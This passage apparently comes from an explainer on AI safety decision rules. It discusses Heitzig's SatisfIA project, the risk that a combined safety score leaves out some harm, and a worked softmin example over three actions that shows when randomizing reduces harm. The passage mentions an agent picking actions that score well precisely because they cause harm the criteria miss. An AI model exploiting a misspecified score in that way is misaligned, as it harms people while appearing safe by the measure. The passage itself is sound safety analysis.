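A combined score that passes all these checks can still leave something out. Heitzig's SatisfIA project warns designers against combining every plausible criterion and treating the result as the final measure of safety. If they have forgotten an aspect, the combined score is misspecified, and an agent that strictly minimizes it has the same problem as one that maximizes a flawed reward. The project therefore recommends a softmin rule however carefully the designers have combined the criteria.

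Suppose the three criteria miss a serious harm that only C causes. An agent that strictly minimizes the score always chooses C. With the swing weights above and β = 1, the softmin rule chooses it 39% of the time. If only A causes the harm, strict minimization does better because it never chooses A, whereas the softmin rule does so 29% of the time. Randomizing therefore helps only if the actions with the best scores are especially likely to cause harm that the criteria miss. That is plausible when an agent searches through thousands of actions, since some may score well precisely because they do harm in a way the criteria don't measure.

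How often the agent faces the choice also matters. An agent that chooses C 39% of the time has a 99% chance of choosing it at least once in ten such decisions. If the harm adds up gradually, the agent still causes less than half as much as it would by always choosing C, but if a single occurrence does irreversible harm, choosing at random only delays that harm.
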